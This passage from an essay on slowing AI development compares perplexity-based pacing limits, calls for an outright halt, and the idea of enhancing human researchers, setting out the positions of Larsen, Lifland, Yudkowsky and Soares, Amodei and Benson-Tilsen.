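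A limit could instead depend on what people have learned. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, discuss an idea from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Companies would agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They would not train models past those limits until people had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. This fits the hope of understanding AI in steps better than a fixed number of days would, because each step would wait until the previous one had succeeded.

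Larsen and colleagues think the proposal would be good but prefer other ways of slowing down. They point out that companies could game the measure, for example by building a model that predicts text badly in some irrelevant way but is otherwise extremely capable. Someone would also have to define the milestone. If it depended only on how often researchers detect problems, companies could reach it without anyone understanding much.

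### The case for a halt first

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect enhanced people to keep up with AI. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from their supplement, compares the idea to using 1908 technology to build a cyborg horse that could compete with the Model T Ford. Such a horse may be possible in principle, but nobody could have built one in time, even with a head start of up to twenty years.

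Yudkowsky and Soares think enhancement could help only after AI development stops. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that a large number of enhanced researchers might need years or decades to solve alignment. Less capable AI might speed up the biotechnology, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the enhanced researchers could then design a safe superintelligence quickly under the pressure of an arms race. The hazard-rate figures support them. If the risk stays at 5% a year, a 30-year plan has about a one-in-five chance of finishing in time. A reliable halt to AI development would largely remove that problem.

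Lifland also wants a pause, though not mainly for the sake of enhancement. He wants companies to stop AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would want companies to resume development as slowly as they could without losing the race.

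Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to slow AI development but rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes people can build AI safely, doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first, and doesn't want to give up its benefits. He and Lifland agree that researchers need more time, but disagree about how much they need and whether governments could get it for them.

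Another objection is that researchers might learn little during a halt. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general AI to study, and they relied heavily on theory and small experiments. Amodei says that slowing down in 2023 would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria, whereas today's models are a "gold mine". The objection is weaker now because researchers could keep studying today's models during a halt, and would probably have enough unexplained behaviour to keep them busy for years. What they learned might still not apply to a much more capable system.

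The objection hardly affects enhancement, since biologists don't need stronger AI models to study stem cells. Benson-Tilsen worries that people will win a pause and then fail to use it because nobody started the slow work early enough. He argues that if enhancement is what eventually makes the world safe, having it ready a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.
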